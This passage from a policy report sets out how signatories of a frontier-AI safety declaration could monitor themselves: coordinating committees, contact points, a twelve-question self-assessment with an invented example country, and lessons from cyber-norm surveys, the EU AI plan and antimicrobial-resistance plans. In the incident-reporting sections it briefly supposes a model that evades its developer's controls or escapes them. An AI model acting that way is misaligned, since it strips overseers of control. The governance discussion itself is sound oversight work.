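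The same people stressed the value of the Red Cross, because officials move on every few years while its lawyer stays and remembers what earlier officials agreed. They also wanted the government to keep the lead, so that a committee would not depend entirely on outsiders.

This is advice from practitioners, and nobody seems to have tested it by systematically comparing active and dormant committees. A legal basis is clearly not enough. Panama's government rewrote its committee's decree in 2022 and cut the number of members, but the committee still needed a formal relaunch in July 2025. A secretariat and a few members who keep attending probably matter more than a legal basis.

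The comparison with AI has limits, too. The Geneva Conventions are binding, and a large organisation, the Red Cross, has spent decades helping states to apply them. Frontier AI has no equivalent organisation. A university or national academy could provide the institutional memory. LawZero would be an awkward choice because it signed the declaration itself.

### A contact point as the minimum

A government with few officials could start by naming one contact person. The United Nations has a directory of such people for serious cyber incidents, so that a state under attack knows whom to call in another government. *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the idea to expert reports from 2013 and 2015. In 2022 states agreed to build the directory, and the General Assembly welcomed it a year later, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the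 UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

When the UN's global directory of contact points on ICT security launched in 2024, 92 states had nominated contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*. That was slightly under half of the UN's members, although a government has to provide little more than a name and a telephone number. interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity* notes that the directory has both technical and diplomatic contacts. The same split would suit AI, since the person who understands a failed safety test can rarely speak for the government.

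A contact point for the Paris Declaration would receive questions about the six commitments, find the official who can answer each question, and pass on the reply. Bahrain or Sierra Leone could do this without a new committee. The contact point couldn't judge whether an answer was true and would have no power over a ministry that ignored the question.

Even this can be a burden. At a United Nations meeting, Vanuatu's delegate supported the cyber directory but spoke for administrations that run all such channels "often through the same handful of officials". The delegate asked for clear guidance on which channel served which purpose, and for no duplication. A small state could reasonably give the AI role to its existing cyber contact. The declaration, in the copy from the Government of the Netherlands, calls for rapid alert systems to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. However,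 emergencies are only one of the six subjects, and a cyber contact may not know who is drafting the liability bill.

### Who could report in four countries

The declaration refers to "competent national authorities" but does not name any. The table below therefore lists the bodies in Britain, Japan, Canada and France whose existing work comes closest to each commitment. Britain's and Japan's signatures are still unconfirmed.

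| Commitment | Britain | Japan | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute | INESIA, the national AI evaluation institute |
| Evaluation findings | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute | INESIA |
| Standards and oversight | No authority with power over frontier models as such | AI Strategy Headquarters, which can advise but not penalise | No authority with power over frontier models as such | European Commission |
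| Large-scale damage | Ministry of Justice; Law Commission | Ministry of Justice; Consumer Affairs Agency | Department of Justice for federal law; the provinces for most of the rest | Ministry of Justice |
| Incident reporting | National Cyber Security Centre for cyber incidents | National Cybersecurity Office for cyber incidents | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security for cyber incidents | ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; European Commission for serious incidents under the AI Act |
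| Whistleblower channels | Department for Business and Trade for the law; no channel specific to frontier AI | Consumer Affairs Agency | Nobody for most private-sector staff | Defender of Rights |

Each of the four countries has an institute that could report on testing but not on the whole declaration. Britain's belongs to the science and technology ministry and has no statute of its own, so it mostly tests what developers agree to show it. Canada's is part of the industry department. France's INESIA links several existing bodies and has no separate legal personality.

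Japan has the firmest basis for a committee. A 2025 law created the AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister heads and which includes all ministers. It could ask any ministry to report on its progress, although it will need officials to read the reports. In France, the general secretariat for defence and national security would be a natural choice for a committee's secretariat, because it helps to steer INESIA, works for the prime minister and routinely coordinates ministries.

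In Britain, the new cabinet committee on AI that Andy Burnham will chair could keep track of the commitments. It should have plenty of authority, but cabinet committees normally keep their papers secret, so outsiders would learn what it found only if it published a separate report.

The whistleblower row shows how much the countries differ. France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority, must already report every two years to the president and both houses of parliament on how whistleblower protection is working. France therefore has something close to an independent monitoring body for this one commitment, and could simply ask it to cover AI. Canada's nearest equivalent, the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, deals with wrongdoing in the federal public sector.

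Another difficulty in monitoring liability in Canada is that most of the law on compensation between private parties is provincial. A federal committee could report faithfully on its own departments and still miss most of the relevant law.

The incident row obscures a gap in who receives reports of the "serious cyber and AI control incidents" that the declaration covers. A cybersecurity agency will accept a report about a model that has broken into a company's network. It is much less clear who should be told about a model that evaded its developer's controls during training and harmed nobody outside the company. The European Commission receives reports of some such incidents under the AI Act. In the other three countries, the safety institute is the likeliest candidate, but reporting to it would generally be voluntary.

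### When an institute reports on itself

An institute that writes its government's report has to assess its own conduct, though a government may be tempted to arrange it this way because the institute already does much of the work. For example, an institute might test twelve models in a year, publish findings on four and class the findings on the other eight as sensitive. If it also wrote the government's report, it would certify that it had published all its non-sensitive findings, and few people would be able to contradict it.

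A safety institute would have other reasons to be lenient. Its access to unreleased models may depend on developers' goodwill, and its budget comes from a ministry that it would be assessing. Its reputation can also be a diplomatic asset. Burnham offered the British institute's expertise to the other governments at the Paris meeting, Libnanews reported, and Japan's prime minister cited the Japanese institute's expertise. Neither leader would welcome a finding that their institute had fallen short.

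The reply is that nobody else could do the job, because judging whether a test result would help someone build a weapon takes both specialist knowledge and a security clearance, and few people outside the institutes have both. This is a good argument where secret material is involved, mainly in evaluation findings and incident reports. It has hardly any force on liability or whistleblowers, where the evidence is mostly public and an employment lawyer will understand it better than a machine-learning researcher.

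The point about clearances is also weaker than it looks, because some oversight bodies already handle secret material. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee consists of parliamentarians who read classified material and publish reports with the secrets removed. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examines secret work across the government. Such bodies lack people who understand AI models, but they could hire one or two.

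They might also borrow a tester from a partner institute. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) announced closer cooperation between the British and Canadian institutes, so a Canadian tester could check a sample of the findings that Britain had withheld. Partners who need each other's help are unlikely to be harsh, but they would at least notice if findings had been labelled "sensitive" merely because they were embarrassing.

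The sensible division is for the institute to supply the evidence and for someone else to decide whether the government has kept the commitment.

### A model mandate

The following mandate is for a medium-sized signatory with a safety institute. Its structure is based on that of the humanitarian-law committees, but it adds a duty to report, which most of those committees lack.

1. The prime minister establishes the committee by decree, or by a published cabinet decision where the constitution makes no use of decrees.
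2. The committee tracks what the government has done to carry out the Paris Declaration and any later declaration on frontier AI safety that it signs.
3. A senior official from the prime minister's office takes the chair. The ministries for digital affairs, justice, employment, foreign affairs and finance each have a seat, as do the cybersecurity agency and the AI safety institute.
4. Each of these bodies appoints one official who can speak for it, and one deputy.
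5. Parliament appoints three outside members who have no financial ties to AI developers. They may leave the room for classified items but can add a dissent to any report.
6. Two full-time officials in the prime minister's office form the secretariat, with their own line in the budget.
7. The chair, the digital and justice ministries and the institute meet monthly, and the full committee meets every quarter.
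8. Members answer the secretariat's written questions within 30 days, and the report names those who do not.
9. The institute supplies technical evidence but takes no part in rating its own work. A reviewer with a security clearance, from outside the institute, checks a sample of the findings it has withheld.
10. The committee reports to parliament by 9 May 2027 and once a year after that. It publishes the report the same day, including a list of commitments for which no body is responsible.

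The committee has eleven seats, including the chair and the outside members, which is one short of a large committee by Latin American standards. Some members will probably be inactive, so the seventh line creates a core group. Developers have no seat, although the ICRC suggests inviting arms manufacturers, where a country has them, so that they learn which weapons the law forbids. An AI committee has to judge whether ministries are overseeing developers properly, and its members will find that harder to discuss with a developer present. They can invite companies to give evidence instead.

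The ICRC similarly worries that officials may stop speaking frankly if campaigners and journalists are full members. It suggests inviting them to particular meetings instead, or giving a seat to the national human rights commission. The mandate above gives up some frankness in return for members who can object in public. A government that finds this loss too great could instead let the outsiders comment on the draft report and publish their comments with it.

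### Signs that a committee exists only on paper

Any one of the following can have an innocent explanation, particularly in a small administration. Several together are a bad sign.

- The committee has not met for a year, or nobody can say when it last did.
- It has no budget, and its secretary does the work on top of another job.
- Ministries keep sending different junior officials, who can only promise to pass the question on.
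- The government has revised the decree more recently than the committee has produced a document.
- Its reports list conferences and strategies but never record a commitment as not kept.
- No ministry can point to a bill, rule or budget that it changed on the committee's advice.
- Nobody replies to messages sent to the official address. The UN checks its cyber directory in much this way, by sending the contacts a test message and seeing who answers, and any journalist could do the same.

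## Designing the self-assessment questionnaire

Once a government has a committee or a contact point, someone has to write the questions for its ministries. A shared questionnaire is worth some effort, because if every signatory of the Paris Declaration writes its own, nobody can compare Norway's answers with Canada's. The completed questionnaire is a self-assessment, a government's own account of what it has done, usually given on a standard form. Governments tend to judge themselves leniently, but only they know some of the facts, such as how many incident reports an office has received.

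Several international bodies already run questionnaires of this kind. None covers the six commitments, but their designers faced most of the same choices.

### The UN survey on cyber norms

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One norm is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. The General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the norms, which, like the Paris Declaration, had no deadline or penalty.

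Canada, France and the Netherlands, all later signatories in Paris, were among the states that proposed a survey on the norms in April 2020. Their plan, set out in the *Joint Proposal* (2020) from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), had two open questions on each norm, one on the steps a government had taken and one on any barriers or gaps in capacity. Governments could answer the whole survey every three years or one part each year. The UN Secretary-General would compile the answers, and regional organisations and others would use them to design help for states that needed it.

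UNIDIR's *National Survey of Implementation of United Nations Recommendations* has four parts, on international law, the norms, confidence-building measures (such as naming contact points) and capacity-building (help that states give or receive). A UN working group recommended the survey in 2021, and UNIDIR and Australia launched an online version in March 2022.

The online version replaced the open question on steps taken with a closed one. For each norm, a government ticks "Yes", "Under consideration" or "No" to say whether it has "taken actions consistent with this norm". If it ticks either of the first two, it describes each measure in up to 200 words, marks it as in development, ongoing or completed, and adds a link if there is one. If it ticks "No", it goes straight to a list of obstacles, which may be political, organisational or financial, or a lack of staff or knowledge.

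This opening question is very easy to pass because a single action consistent with the norm is enough for a "Yes". A government could train its officials in a norm, break it the following week, and still truthfully answer "Yes". Another norm is that states should consider all relevant information after a cyber incident, and it is hard to imagine any government admitting that it does not. The new routing also weakened the question on obstacles. Under the 2020 plan every government would have answered it, but now those that tick "Yes" have little reason to mention that their system is unfinished.

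Governments can skip any question and choose whether to publish their answers, and UNIDIR saves nothing they type into the form. To publish, a government emails UNIDIR a PDF, and UNIDIR confirms with the country's UN mission or another national authority that the sender is genuine. UNIDIR then posts the document unedited, without checking whether the answers are true, and will take it down whenever the government asks.

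There seems to be no public count of completed or published surveys. Nobody could count all the completed ones, because a government can fill in the form and download it without telling anyone. Published answers appear on each country's page of the Cyber Policy Portal, according to a user guide by UNIDIR (2024). Australia announced in a statement in UNIDIR's database that it would publish its first self-assessment on the portal.

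Kastelic's *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026) found support for the survey across regions in the UN talks of 2021 to 2025, and South Korea and Ghana reported that it had helped them make domestic policy. Russia and Iran opposed tools of this kind. The final report of the talks did not name the survey, but it mentioned a rival checklist by the chair, which states agreed to keep discussing.

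In 2012 a peace group sent a questionnaire to every state in the Conference on Disarmament and every other state with a mission in Geneva, and reminded them twice. According to CPNN, a peace movement's news site, eight states replied, including Finland, and the General Assembly's own requests on the same subjects drew about seven or eight replies. The source is weak and the case does not concern cyber norms, but it suggests that a general invitation to all governments is a poor way to get answers. The Paris signatories are few enough to telephone individually.

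### The OECD worksheet

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a toolkit that helps governments find gaps in their AI policy. Its preparation worksheet, which the OECD (2026) published in June, contains 85 questions in six groups: 21 on governance and institutions, 18 on human capital and education, 13 on research, 13 on data, 10 on computing power and 10 on AI adoption. For each question, an official ticks "No / Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes / Implemented".

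None of the worksheet's 85 items mentions frontier AI. The closest cover managing the risks of agentic AI (systems that act with greater autonomy), identifying AI systems that threaten national security, reporting incidents, coordinating regulators and obtaining redress for harm. A government could truthfully tick "Yes / Implemented" for all of these without having any rule on the most capable models. The redress item, for instance, requires only some legal or administrative route for people harmed by AI, which ordinary courts may already provide. No item covers whistleblowers or publishing the results of model tests.

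One question is whether the country has signed binding instruments, voluntary initiatives or non-binding declarations on AI. Any country that signed the Paris Declaration can keep ticking "Yes", whatever it does afterwards.

The scale has faults that a drafter can easily avoid. "No / Don't know" covers both a government that has no incident rules and one whose official forgot to ask the cybersecurity agency. The first government may need a law, while the second only needs its official to call the agency. The scale is also reversed for the question of whether legal barriers restrict companies' access to cloud computing. "Yes / Implemented" is the bad answer there, so anyone who added up the "Yes" answers would give a country credit for its barriers.

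The worksheet also has no space to name a law, provide a link or describe an obstacle. This makes it quick to complete, which may be enough for a government that privately wants to know where it stands. But an outsider who saw the completed form would learn which boxes an official had chosen and have no way to check the answers.

### UNESCO and the Hiroshima process

The member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The recommendation isn't binding, but UNESCO's constitution obliges members to report on what they have done about its recommendations, in this case every four years. The Paris signatories could also have combined voluntary commitments with compulsory reporting. However, UNESCO has no real penalty for members that don't report.

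UNESCO also offers countries a Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire on law, society, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. An expert or research group usually fills it in with UNESCO and a national team that includes officials, academics, and people from companies and civil society. Several dozen countries have started the process, often with donor money. The result is a country report with recommendations, which UNESCO and the government can use to plan further work. Chile, one of the first to finish, updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its congress in 2024, though it had been working on AI policy for years and might have done both anyway.

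The questionnaire offers little on frontier models, but its division of labour is useful. An outside expert has less reason to flatter the government and can do the writing for a small administration. But the work takes months and costs money, so it would be hard to repeat every year.

Companies rather than states answer the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process, which the OECD opened in February 2025. Developers write free-text answers on subjects such as how they identify risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking their accuracy. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Full publication works well for readers, but free text is hard to compare because one company can answer a question by describing its thresholds for dangerous capabilities while another answers the same question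 by describing its values.

| Instrument | Who answers | Answer format | Evidence required | Publication | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber-norms survey | Governments | Three boxes, then short descriptions or a list of obstacles | None, but links are welcome | Optional, and the government can withdraw its answers | No public total |
| OECD worksheet | Governments | 85 questions with four boxes each | None | No provision on the worksheet | No public total |
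| UNESCO readiness assessment | An expert with a national team | Figures, closed questions and descriptions | Documents and statistics that the expert collects | Country report | Several dozen countries have started |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies and other developers | Free text | None, but links are welcome | All submitted reports | Twenty in the first round, with no fixed list of who should answer |

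The last column contains no true response rates. Calculating one requires knowing how many governments received the questions and how many replied. The Paris signatories could easily publish both numbers.

There is also little direct evidence on how the wording of a form affects governments. Most research on questionnaires concerns individuals, who are usually more willing to return a short form than a long one. The advice below is therefore based mainly on the incentives of the officials who have to answer.

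### Open and closed questions

An open question such as "What steps has your government taken?" lets an official describe steps the drafter didn't foresee. But it implies that there were some, so an official with nothing to report will probably list conferences. A closed question makes it easier to say "No", takes a few seconds to answer and produces responses that a monitor can count. The best format is probably a closed question about one fact, with a short space below it for details.

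The drafter should leave out words like "adequate" and "effective", because respondents will decide for themselves what they mean. In the OECD worksheet, officials judge whether their country's data protection rules are "effectively implemented and enforced", and the people best placed to answer may be the ones who enforce those rules.

Where numbers exist, it is better to ask for them than for descriptions. An official can call a whistleblower channel "active" after it has received two emails without quite lying. To report that it received twenty, the official would have to give a figure that colleagues would know was false.

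Each question should also be about one thing. If a single box covered the whole whistleblower promise, a country with an encrypted mailbox but no protection against dismissal could tick it.

### Evidence

Asking for supporting documents makes exaggeration harder, but it also makes the form slower to complete, which may put off small administrations. A reasonable compromise is to require a document only when a government claims to have adopted a measure or put it in force. Governments that have done neither can then answer "no" without attaching anything, which is quicker than exaggerating. A ministry that wants credit for a law will usually have the reference to hand.

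References should cite a section or page, because a link to a ministry's home page or a 200-page strategy can hide the fact that the measure does not exist. If a document is secret, the official can give its title, date and owner. If the title is also secret, the official can say so and name an oversight body that has seen the document.

### Plans and laws in force

Governments like to announce measures, and a form that doesn't separate announcements from rules in operation will make signatories look more active than they are. UNIDIR's status box "ongoing" is ambiguous because it could mean continued drafting or a law that officials apply every day. The OECD's "In progress" has much the same problem.

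A box for measures that are adopted but not yet in force covers cases that neither "Planned" nor "Implemented" describes correctly. On the day of the Paris signing, for example, the EU's new product liability rules were final but still a month from their national deadline.

A measure should count as planned only if a public document names it and gives a date. Otherwise almost any government can say it is planning almost anything. The date also helps in the next round, when the secretariat can show the ministry its earlier answer and ask what happened.

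### Obstacles

A space for describing obstacles helps with honesty, since officials can admit to a gap more comfortably if they can also explain it. The explanation also helps readers see what might close the gap. If a state has no incident office, for example, money would fix a shortage of engineers but not a quarrel between two ministries.

The incentive to be candid varies between countries. The sponsors of the UN survey wanted the answers to guide assistance, so a poorer state could gain by reporting a gap and might even exaggerate it. Sierra Leone, if its signature is confirmed, could be in that position, whereas France could expect only criticism for reporting a gap.

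UNIDIR's box for political barriers gives the example that the issue isn't a priority on the political agenda. Few officials will tick it, because they would be saying in public that their own minister doesn't care. It would be better to ask for the date when the cabinet or parliament last discussed the measure, because a blank would give the same information without making the official accuse anyone.

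All governments should see the question on obstacles, including those that answer "In force", because a law can be in force while the office that applies it has no staff.

### Publication and secrets

UNIDIR intends its survey to help a state assess itself and track its progress, help its agencies coordinate, and build trust between states through published answers. These purposes can conflict. Officials can be blunt about what is missing if they expect only colleagues to read the form, but they will be careful if they expect journalists to read it. UNIDIR therefore lets governments answer first and decide afterwards whether to publish. This protects candour inside the government, but the published answers are likely to be the more flattering ones.

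For the Paris Declaration, it seems better to announce in advance that the answers will be public, along with the names of governments that sent none. Some answers will be blander as a result, and the closed questions and the numbers are meant to limit this.

A confidential annex can hold information that a government can't publish, such as the details of a weakness that a developer has not yet repaired. UNIDIR similarly lets governments save contact details in a separate file. The public form should still show how many items are in the annex and the general reason for each. Otherwise, "confidential" would be the easiest answer on the form, and readers would not know whether a government had withheld one test or fifty.

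### Length and timing

The 2020 plan proposed a full survey every three years, while UNIDIR now suggests an interval of no more than 12 to 24 months. Three years is too long for frontier AI, since an office could open and close between two rounds. The rounds could follow the dates in the model mandate, with the first in May 2027 and one each year after. From the second round on, ministries can confirm last year's answers and change only those that are out of date.

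Officials may have to answer similar questions about the September Call for Control, the Paris Declaration and perhaps a Manchester Compact. In the cyber talks, a commenter in UNIDIR's database argued for replacing several separate requests for information with one standard survey. The same approach would suit AI, with a core of shared questions and a few extra for each text.

A form also feels shorter if each official sees only a small part of it. ASEAN (2025), the association of Southeast Asian states, names the agencies that should review each part of its checklist on the cyber norms. For example, policy divisions review the policy part, and computer emergency teams help with the operational part.

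Before sending out the questionnaire, the secretariat should have two officials from the same country answer it separately. If their answers differ, the wording is probably the problem.

### Twelve questions on the six commitments

The module below has two questions for each commitment. Most odd-numbered questions are about whether a rule or body exists, and the even-numbered ones are about what the government has done with it. Where the table says "status", the official chooses one of these answers.

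- **No measure.** Nothing exists, and no public document sets a date for it.
- **Planned.** A public document names the measure and gives a date.
- **Adopted.** The decision is final but has not taken effect.
- **In force.** The measure applies now.
- **Elsewhere.** Another level of government is responsible, such as the European Commission or a Canadian province. The official names it.
- **Don't know.** The official names the office that should know.

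The official gives the status twice, for the baseline date of 9 November 2026 and for the day of the report. The official must cite a document for a status of "Adopted" or "In force". Every question also has spaces for obstacles and for the post of the official who answered. The numbers cover the period since the last report or, in the first round, since the signing.

| No. | Commitment | Question | Answer | Who answers |
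|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common framework | Does a public body have the written task of working on a common framework for evaluation and risk management? | Status; number of full-time staff on the task | Digital ministry |
| 2 | Common framework | How many tests, methods or data sets has that body released for other states to use? | Number, with a list | AI safety institute |
| 3 | Evaluation findings | Does a written policy define which evaluation findings are sensitive? | Status | AI safety institute |
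| 4 | Evaluation findings | How many evaluations of frontier models have public bodies completed, and what happened to the findings? | Numbers completed, published in full, published in summary and withheld; or "not applicable" if the state tests no models | AI safety institute |
| 5 | Standards and oversight | Can an authority legally require the developer of a frontier model to hand over safety test results? | Status | Digital ministry |
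| 6 | Standards and oversight | How often has the authority used this power, and in how many of those cases did an independent evaluator take part? | Two numbers | The authority |
| 7 | Large-scale damage | Does the law make clear who is liable if a frontier model causes large-scale damage? | Status, separately for damage at home and abroad | Justice ministry |
| 8 | Large-scale damage | What, if anything, has the government done since signing to clarify that law? | Nothing; review begun; review published; bill tabled; law passed | Justice ministry |
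| 9 | Incident reporting | Must developers report serious incidents involving frontier models to a named office? | Status, separately for cyber incidents and for models that escape their developer's control; time limit in hours | Cybersecurity agency |
| 10 | Incident reporting | How many reports has the office received, and how many has it shared with another government? | Two numbers | Cybersecurity agency |
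| 11 | Whistleblower channels | Does the law forbid retaliation against people who report a systemic AI risk, even if nobody has broken a law? | Status, separately for employees and contractors | Employment ministry |
| 12 | Whistleblower channels | How many reports has the confidential channel received, and how many did staff answer within three months? | Two numbers, or "no channel" | The office that runs the channel |

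The eighth question includes the words "if anything" because the item on damage is only an acknowledgement. The ninth covers cyber incidents and loss of control in separate parts because a state may have a good system for the first and none for the second. The three-month period in the twelfth is the EU whistleblower directive's limit for giving feedback to the person who reported. Countries outside the EU may have a different limit, but they can still use three months to answer the question.

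An answer of zero to the tenth question is as hard to interpret as an unused whistleblower channel, but the answer to the ninth will at least show whether developers had to report.

### Two answers from an invented country

Marenia is an invented signatory outside the EU, with a small AI safety institute and an old whistleblower law. The tables show two ways its officials might answer the fourth and eleventh questions in May 2027. The facts about Marenia are the same in both columns.

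**Question 4: evaluations of frontier models**

| Field | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | "Our institute regularly tests leading models." | 7 |
| Published in full | "Wherever possible" | 2 |
| Published in summary | Blank | 1 |
| Withheld | "Only sensitive findings" | 4. Three could help an attacker, and one concerns a fault that the developer is still repairing. |
| Evidence | Link to the institute's home page | Numbered list of all seven evaluations, with links to the three publications |
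| Obstacles | "None" | The signatories have not agreed on a common format. Two developers' contracts allow them to delay publication by 90 days. |
| Answered by | "Government of Marenia" | Head of testing, AI safety institute |

None of the official's sentences in the poor answer is plainly false, but a reader would probably guess from them that Marenia publishes most of its findings, when it withheld more than half. Given the good answer, a reviewer with a security clearance could pick two of the four withheld reports from the list and check whether they had to stay secret. An opposition politician could also ask why a developer may delay publication for 90 days.

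**Question 11: protection from retaliation**

| Field | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, 9 November 2026 | "In force" | No measure |
| Employees, 9 May 2027 | "In force" | Planned: a bill is due in September 2027 |
| Contractors, both dates | Blank | No measure |
| Evidence | "Marenia has a proud tradition of protecting whistleblowers." | Whistleblower Act 2018, section 4, which covers reports of crimes only; the government's list of planned bills, page 12 |
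| Obstacles | "None" | The justice and employment ministries disagree about whether the bill should cover contractors. |
| Answered by | "Government of Marenia" | Head of employment law, employment ministry |

The official who wrote the poor answer may have believed it, because Marenia does have a whistleblower act. But the official overlooked the last part of the question, about risks that arise even when nobody has broken a law. The requirement to cite a section might have prevented this mistake, since the official would have had to read the act.

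If the secretariat simply counted "In force" boxes, the careless official's country would score higher than the careful one's. The secretariat should therefore check the evidence before it counts any answers, and send back those that have none. In this case, it could ask the ministry which section of the act protects an engineer who reports a lawful but dangerous release. If the ministry cannot name one within the 30 days that the model mandate allows, the secretariat should record the answer as unsupported.

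## Writing a national action plan that can be monitored

A self-assessment records where a government stands, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. Officials in Marenia, the invented country from the last section, could answer in May 2027 that they had planned a whistleblower bill, and give the same answer a year later with a new date. A national action plan is a published list of the measures a government intends to take. A well-written plan lets outsiders see which measures are late and whom to ask about them.

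Governments have written national action plans after agreeing to other non-binding texts. The records on AI strategy in Europe, drug-resistant infections and open government are detailed enough to learn from. In all three fields, writing the plan was rarely the main difficulty.

### What each measure needs

If a plan says only, "We will strengthen the protection of whistleblowers in the AI industry," almost any action would fulfil it. A monitor could check much more if the plan said, "By 30 September 2027 the employment minister will table a bill to protect people, including contractors, who report systemic AI risks. Drafting will cost €70,000, from the ministry's legislation budget."

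The second version contains a measure, a task that someone can finish and a monitor can recognise as finished. It has an owner, who should be the holder of a single post, because if four ministries share responsibility, each will probably blame the others for a delay. It also has a date and a budget line, the entry in the state budget that will supply the money. It still lacks an indicator with a starting value, which here would be that the present law covers only reports of crimes. It also lacks a review, in which someone outside the ministry compares the plan with the facts and publishes the result.

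Some evidence suggests that owners and measurable goals help. The National Audit Office of Lithuania published a comparative audit of how well countries had prepared for AI, which used more than 92 structured questions and ended in December 2025. The auditors found that strategies led to action more effectively where governments had made clear who owned the work and how ministries would coordinate. This is only an association, since a well-run government may have both clear owners and finished projects for other reasons.

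Each indicator should also belong to a measure. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes collecting the indicators and then assessing how well they align with the actions in a government's strategy. A drafter can do a simple version in an afternoon by listing measures in one column and their indicators in another. Any measure left without an indicator will be hard to check. Indicators that match no measure, such as the number of AI start-ups, often track something that would have happened anyway.

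### The EU Coordinated Plan on AI

The European Commission adopted a Coordinated Plan on AI in December 2018 and a second one in 2021. The plans mostly concern investment and companies' use of AI, and contain little about the dangers of frontier models. But they resemble what the Paris signatories might attempt, because member states agreed to write national strategies and nobody could force them to. The 2018 plan contained 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the Commission's measures were more detailed than the member states'.

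The deadline for national strategies was June 2019. Ten states had published one by then, five of them before the EU plan existed. By mid-2023 Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none.

The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* found that 24 of the 27 member states had an AI strategy in December 2024. Slovakia was one of the three without one, although the auditors had not listed it as lacking a strategy in 2023. Its AI policy was part of a broader digital strategy, so the OECD and the auditors probably used different definitions. Anyone monitoring how many states have a plan needs to define what qualifies as one.

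The only performance targets in the EU plans were for public and private investment: €20 billion in total for 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year over the next decade. The auditors found no documented assessment to justify these sums and no explanation of how to measure them. They describe the second target as €20 billion a year throughout the decade, while the OECD describes it as an increase to at least that level by 2030. Under the OECD's version, Europe could invest half as much every year until 2029 and still meet the target.

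European investment exceeded the plan's first target, but the gap between American and European investment more than doubled over the same period. A monitor who checked only the target would have reported success, even though the plan's overall goal was for the EU to lead the world in advanced, ethical and secure AI. The Commission still left the targets unchanged in 2021.

The targets also weren't divided into national shares, so no single government could miss them. Nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had set multi-year targets for public spending on AI. The OECD later found that 12 of the 27 states had a dedicated budget for their strategy. The other 15 paid for AI through individual ministries' projects or general digital budgets. Every state reported several initiatives in each area of the plan, but spending is hard to trace in the 15 states without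 a dedicated budget. The lack of AI labels on EU funds makes it harder, as the OECD noted.

Even when a plan specifies a sum, the money may never reach a project. The 2018 plan envisaged €1.5 billion of EU money for facilities where companies could test AI products, but by the time of the audit the Commission had committed €110.8 million. EU spending on AI research in 2021 and 2022 fell €0.6 billion short of its target, mainly because the EU had adopted the whole research programme late, which the AI officials could do little about. A plan should therefore list any earlier decision on which a measure depends, so that a monitor can tell whether the measure's owner is slow or is waiting for that decision.

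Follow-up was the weakest part of the plan. The plan provided for annual reviews, but neither the Commission nor the expert group of national officials carried them out. The group, the only body coordinating the plans, had no comprehensive mandate or terms of reference. In 2022 the Commission drafted one internal report, which covered only some of its own actions and none of the recommendations to member states. The review still revealed several delays, which suggests that even a poor review is useful.

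Between 2020 and 2022, the Commission's research centre also published three comparisons of national strategies, but the Commission then discontinued the work. The centre's mandate to supply investment data covered only 2019 to 2021, so the Commission had no comparable figures for 2022 and 2023. Whoever pays for a plan should pay for its monitoring for at least as long as they fund the plan itself.

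National governments did little better. The OECD (2025) reports that fewer than half of the member states used well-defined indicators for their AI strategies. More than half had evaluated a strategy or initiative, but few had published the results.

The OECD asked governments about budgets, lead bodies, coordination, indicators and evaluations, which are nearly all the parts of a good plan. Most of its other questions were about whether a country had initiatives on a given subject. It did not ask whether governments had finished promised initiatives on time, so its report is a better guide to what governments set up than to what they completed.

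It is unclear how much the EU plan influenced national policy. The auditors credited it with triggering national strategies, although five strategies predated it. In the OECD's survey, 21 states said they had considered the plan in at least some parts of their strategy, but domestic agendas largely determined the content. National officials also wanted more practical guidance on how to reach the plan's goals.

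The audit had some effect. Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI* reported a draft reply in which the member states conceded that the 2018 investment targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" and called for a revised plan. The Council of the EU accepted that research projects need measurable targets, provided that these put no additional burden on member states, a condition that may be hard to meet. The European Commission has since used the OECD's monitoring to inform its Apply AI Strategy.

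### National plans against drug-resistant infections

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics partly because doctors and farmers use the drugs too much, and resistant strains cross borders. In May 2015 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a global action plan and urged members to have national plans within two years. As with frontier AI, several ministries share the work (here health, agriculture and environment), so international guidance recommends a joint committee.

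Each year the WHO and its partner organisations for food, animal health and the environment send governments a questionnaire, the Tracking Antimicrobial Resistance Country Self-Assessment Survey (TrACSS). Officials choose one of five levels for each subject. For the national plan, the lowest level means there is none, and the highest requires far more than a written plan. The organisations publish each country's answers, and outside evaluators have compared them with their own findings.

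WHO and UN figures for 2023 show that most countries had written a plan but few had budgeted for it. By November, 178 countries had developed a plan, roughly nine in ten of the WHO's members. About 52% of countries reported a working committee across ministries, 27% said they were carrying out their plan effectively, and 11% had put money for it in the national budget.

The other 89% may still have spent money on this work. Hospitals pay for infection control and laboratories from their ordinary budgets, and donors cover some costs in poorer countries. But a plan without its own money depends on the priorities of whoever controls those budgets, and they can usually postpone it easily.

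The deadline set in 2015 probably contributed to the problem, because it required governments to have a plan but not to fund it. The WHO published a tool for costing the plans only in 2021, four years after they were due, so many health ministries must have written theirs without knowing well what they would cost. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly set a better target, for at least 60% of countries to have funded plans by 2030. The Paris signatories could count funded plans from the start.

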